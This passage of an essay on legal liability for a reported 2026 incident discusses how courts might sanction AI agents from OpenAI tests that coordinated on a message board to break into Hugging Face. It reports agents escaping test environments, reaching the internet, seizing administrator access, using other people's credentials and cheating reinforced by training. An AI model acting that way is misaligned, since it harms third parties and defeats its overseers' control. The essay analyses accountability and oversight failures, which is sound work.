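If the instances are too short-lived and too numerous to punish, a court might turn to the weights they share. But altering the weights would change every copy that used them, including those that did nothing wrong. About 500 agents used the message board without joining the attack, and at least one refused to take part because it judged another agent's plan malicious. Most of the tens of thousands of agents never found the board.

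The copies that never found the board would perhaps have done the same in the same circumstances, since they had the same weights, but that doesn't justify punishing them. We don't imprison a murderer's identical twin, even if we are convinced that he would have killed too. The shared weights are a better argument for prevention. OpenAI found that training had reinforced a related kind of cheating, which became more common during a training run that contributed to the model mainly responsible. That is a good reason to change the weights to prevent another attack, whichever copies were guilty.

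The attack also involved more than one set of weights. An unreleased internal OpenAI research model drove most of it. Agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available model, copied some private data from Hugging Face into a public dataset. OpenAI quarantined the internal model's weights, which kept its researchers from using the model freely but had no effect on instances that had already stopped.

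Withdrawing GPT-5.6 Sol would have burdened far more people. The version customers use combines weights with instructions and safeguards, and the test had reduced the safeguards. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company's production guardrails would have detected the attack as unsafe. Customers would therefore have lost a product because of what the model did with reduced safeguards.

### The test set-up

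The test helped cause the attack. OpenAI says none of its models had ever produced a correct answer to 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on the message board came from these 198. The agents rarely gave up, and OpenAI found that some took greater risks the longer they worked.

Penalising the test would mean dismantling it, much as medieval courts confiscated the tree a man had fallen from. Nobody would think this punished the test, and a partial repair did not even prevent further harm. In early July, after agents had overloaded the software they all used, OpenAI rebuilt it, which wiped an earlier message board. By 8 July the agents had a new board. People chose the tasks, the safeguards and the date testing resumed, so an investigation of the test soon becomes an investigation of the company.

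### An address for an agent

An authority has to find an agent before sanctioning it. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI linked the attack to its own tests. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), OpenAI discovered it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and learned they had already been revoked.

*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) proposes making some agents answerable by treating personhood as a bundle of rights and duties that a community can grant or impose separately. An agent could then be liable to sanctions without having the right to vote, and without anyone deciding whether it is conscious. But it would have to be "addressable", meaning that people can identify it, communicate with it and make it bear consequences.

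Their model is maritime law, which lets a court arrest a ship when its owner is far away or hidden behind shell companies. If the owner does not come forward and pay, the court can sell the ship. Similarly, a court might seize an agent's operating funds or halt its software. The agent's address could be an entry in an official register or a cryptographic identity, which lets others check who sent a message without relying on a central office.

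Leibo and colleagues focus on long-running agents that remember what they have done, especially those without a known owner. They imagine a program that earns enough to pay for its own servers and keeps running for years after its owner dies. Seizing its money would stop it, so the sanction would affect the agent itself, whether or not it minded.

The agents in the July break-in had chosen names for themselves, but a court could use these names only if somebody could trace each one to a particular run. To punish an agent, the court would need a record linking actions to runs, and the run would have to last until the hearing and have something to lose. If 700 copies shared one identity, it would not show which copy acted, and if each had its own, most of the identities might belong to runs that had ended. A cryptographic identity would also have to be hard to steal. The agents broke into Hugging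 Face partly by using other people's credentials, so they might also have used another agent's identity.

Abbott and Sarch's Responsible Person proposal requires the law to know only who supplied or ran the agent, and that person or company will still exist after the agent has stopped. This is clearly the better approach for the July attack, because it was publicly known within two weeks whose agents they were. It fails when an agent's supplier is dead or untraceable, and Leibo and colleagues' proposal is most useful there. When the owner is known, seizing or deleting a model mainly burdens the owner.

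### What followed

OpenAI delayed its largest training runs, quarantined the weights and promised more isolated tests, tighter limits on internet access and much more monitoring of its agents' reasoning. These measures are meant to prevent another attack, and they restrict agents that had no part in this one.

The authorities turned to OpenAI. On 9 September Senator Josh Hawley wrote to its chief executive, Sam Altman, to open an inquiry, according to Reuters' *OpenAI Faces US Senate Probe into Hugging Face Hack* (2026), and Senator Richard Blumenthal demanded answers from Altman the same day. *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026) reports that a public interest law group sued on 29 September, arguing that "OpenAI is responsible for the conduct of its agents". The group wants a court order to stop the agents from hacking again. OpenAI said the suit had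 no merit.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC on 16 November. He alleges that they misled the public about safety and created a public nuisance, meaning a danger to the community. According to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026), the state wants changes to the company's practices, any profits from the alleged misconduct, and up to $2,500 from each defendant for each violation it can prove. OpenAI told CBS News that the lawsuit singles it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified.

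Counting is difficult here too, because the size of the penalty depends on what the court treats as one violation:

| If each of these were one violation | Number | Penalty for the two defendants together |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents of lost control that OpenAI reported to the state | more than 80 | about $400,000 |
| Agents that joined the attack | about 700 | about $3.5 million |
| Actions that Hugging Face recovered from its records | about 17,600 | about $88 million |

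The court might instead count misleading statements to the public, since these are part of the case. But a judge setting a company's total penalty can ask what it knew, what it earned and what it can afford, and it isn't obvious what these questions would mean for 700 copies of a model.

No court has yet ruled on any of these claims, and no penalty or settlement is known. The only sign of a criminal inquiry is a Vietnamese news report, Soha's *Arizona điều tra OpenAI về AI agent tự hành* (2026), which describes an Arizona investigation into a different matter, agents that entered banks' networks. Other outlets do not seem to have confirmed the report.

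### Negligence or a retribution gap?

Bonta calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" and blames a company culture that puts growth before safety, as quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). He rejects the idea that it was a case of "rogue AI systems run amok". If he is right, somebody at OpenAI was negligent, and the gap that Matthias described does not arise.

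Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes from the technical report that OpenAI missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. OpenAI's own timeline shows an agent leaving a note for others on 12 May. In late May an internal team saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet when they should not have been able to. Agents later gained administrator access to the shared software and then overloaded it. Tests resumed a few days after the outage.

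OpenAI says in its defence that the people who handled the July outage did not know about the message board or understand what it meant. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, also called the attack "very weird and unprecedented". But negligence does not require anyone to foresee the details. A zookeeper who mends a broken bear fence without asking how it broke can be negligent even if he could not have predicted which visitor the bear would bite. Similarly, OpenAI did not have to foresee that 700 agents would cooperate against Hugging Face, only that agents that had already got out might do so again and damage somebody else's systems. By July some of its staff had seen enough to expect that.

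Finding an individual to blame is harder. The people who saw the signs in May might have thought them minor, and those who restarted the tests might not have heard about them. Each might deserve only mild criticism, as Danaher predicted for large teams. A company can still be negligent if it has no reliable way to pass such warnings on, and a fine would then be fair even if no employee deserved one.

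A small retribution gap remains, because no human being deserves to be punished for this break-in as severely as a human hacker would be. A hacker who spent days inside Hugging Face's systems would probably go to prison, while a careless manager deserves a penalty for carelessness, which is usually much lighter.

So far few people seem to want the agents punished. According to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, Hugging Face found that the agents reached no customer content except five datasets that appeared to be connected with the tests. If the agents had broken into a hospital and patients had died, the wish to punish would be much stronger. But the law also punishes careless killing more severely than a careless data breach, so the retribution gap need not grow in proportion to the harm.

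Each incident also makes the next one easier to foresee. California alleges that on 20 September, after OpenAI had tightened its security, an agent escaped from its test environment during a training run and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI allegedly detected this within minutes but took another two hours to stop the run. In May the warnings had reached only part of the company, but by September OpenAI had published a full report on what its agents could do. If California can prove its account, the managers who left the run without an automatic stop will find it much harder to claim they could not have known.
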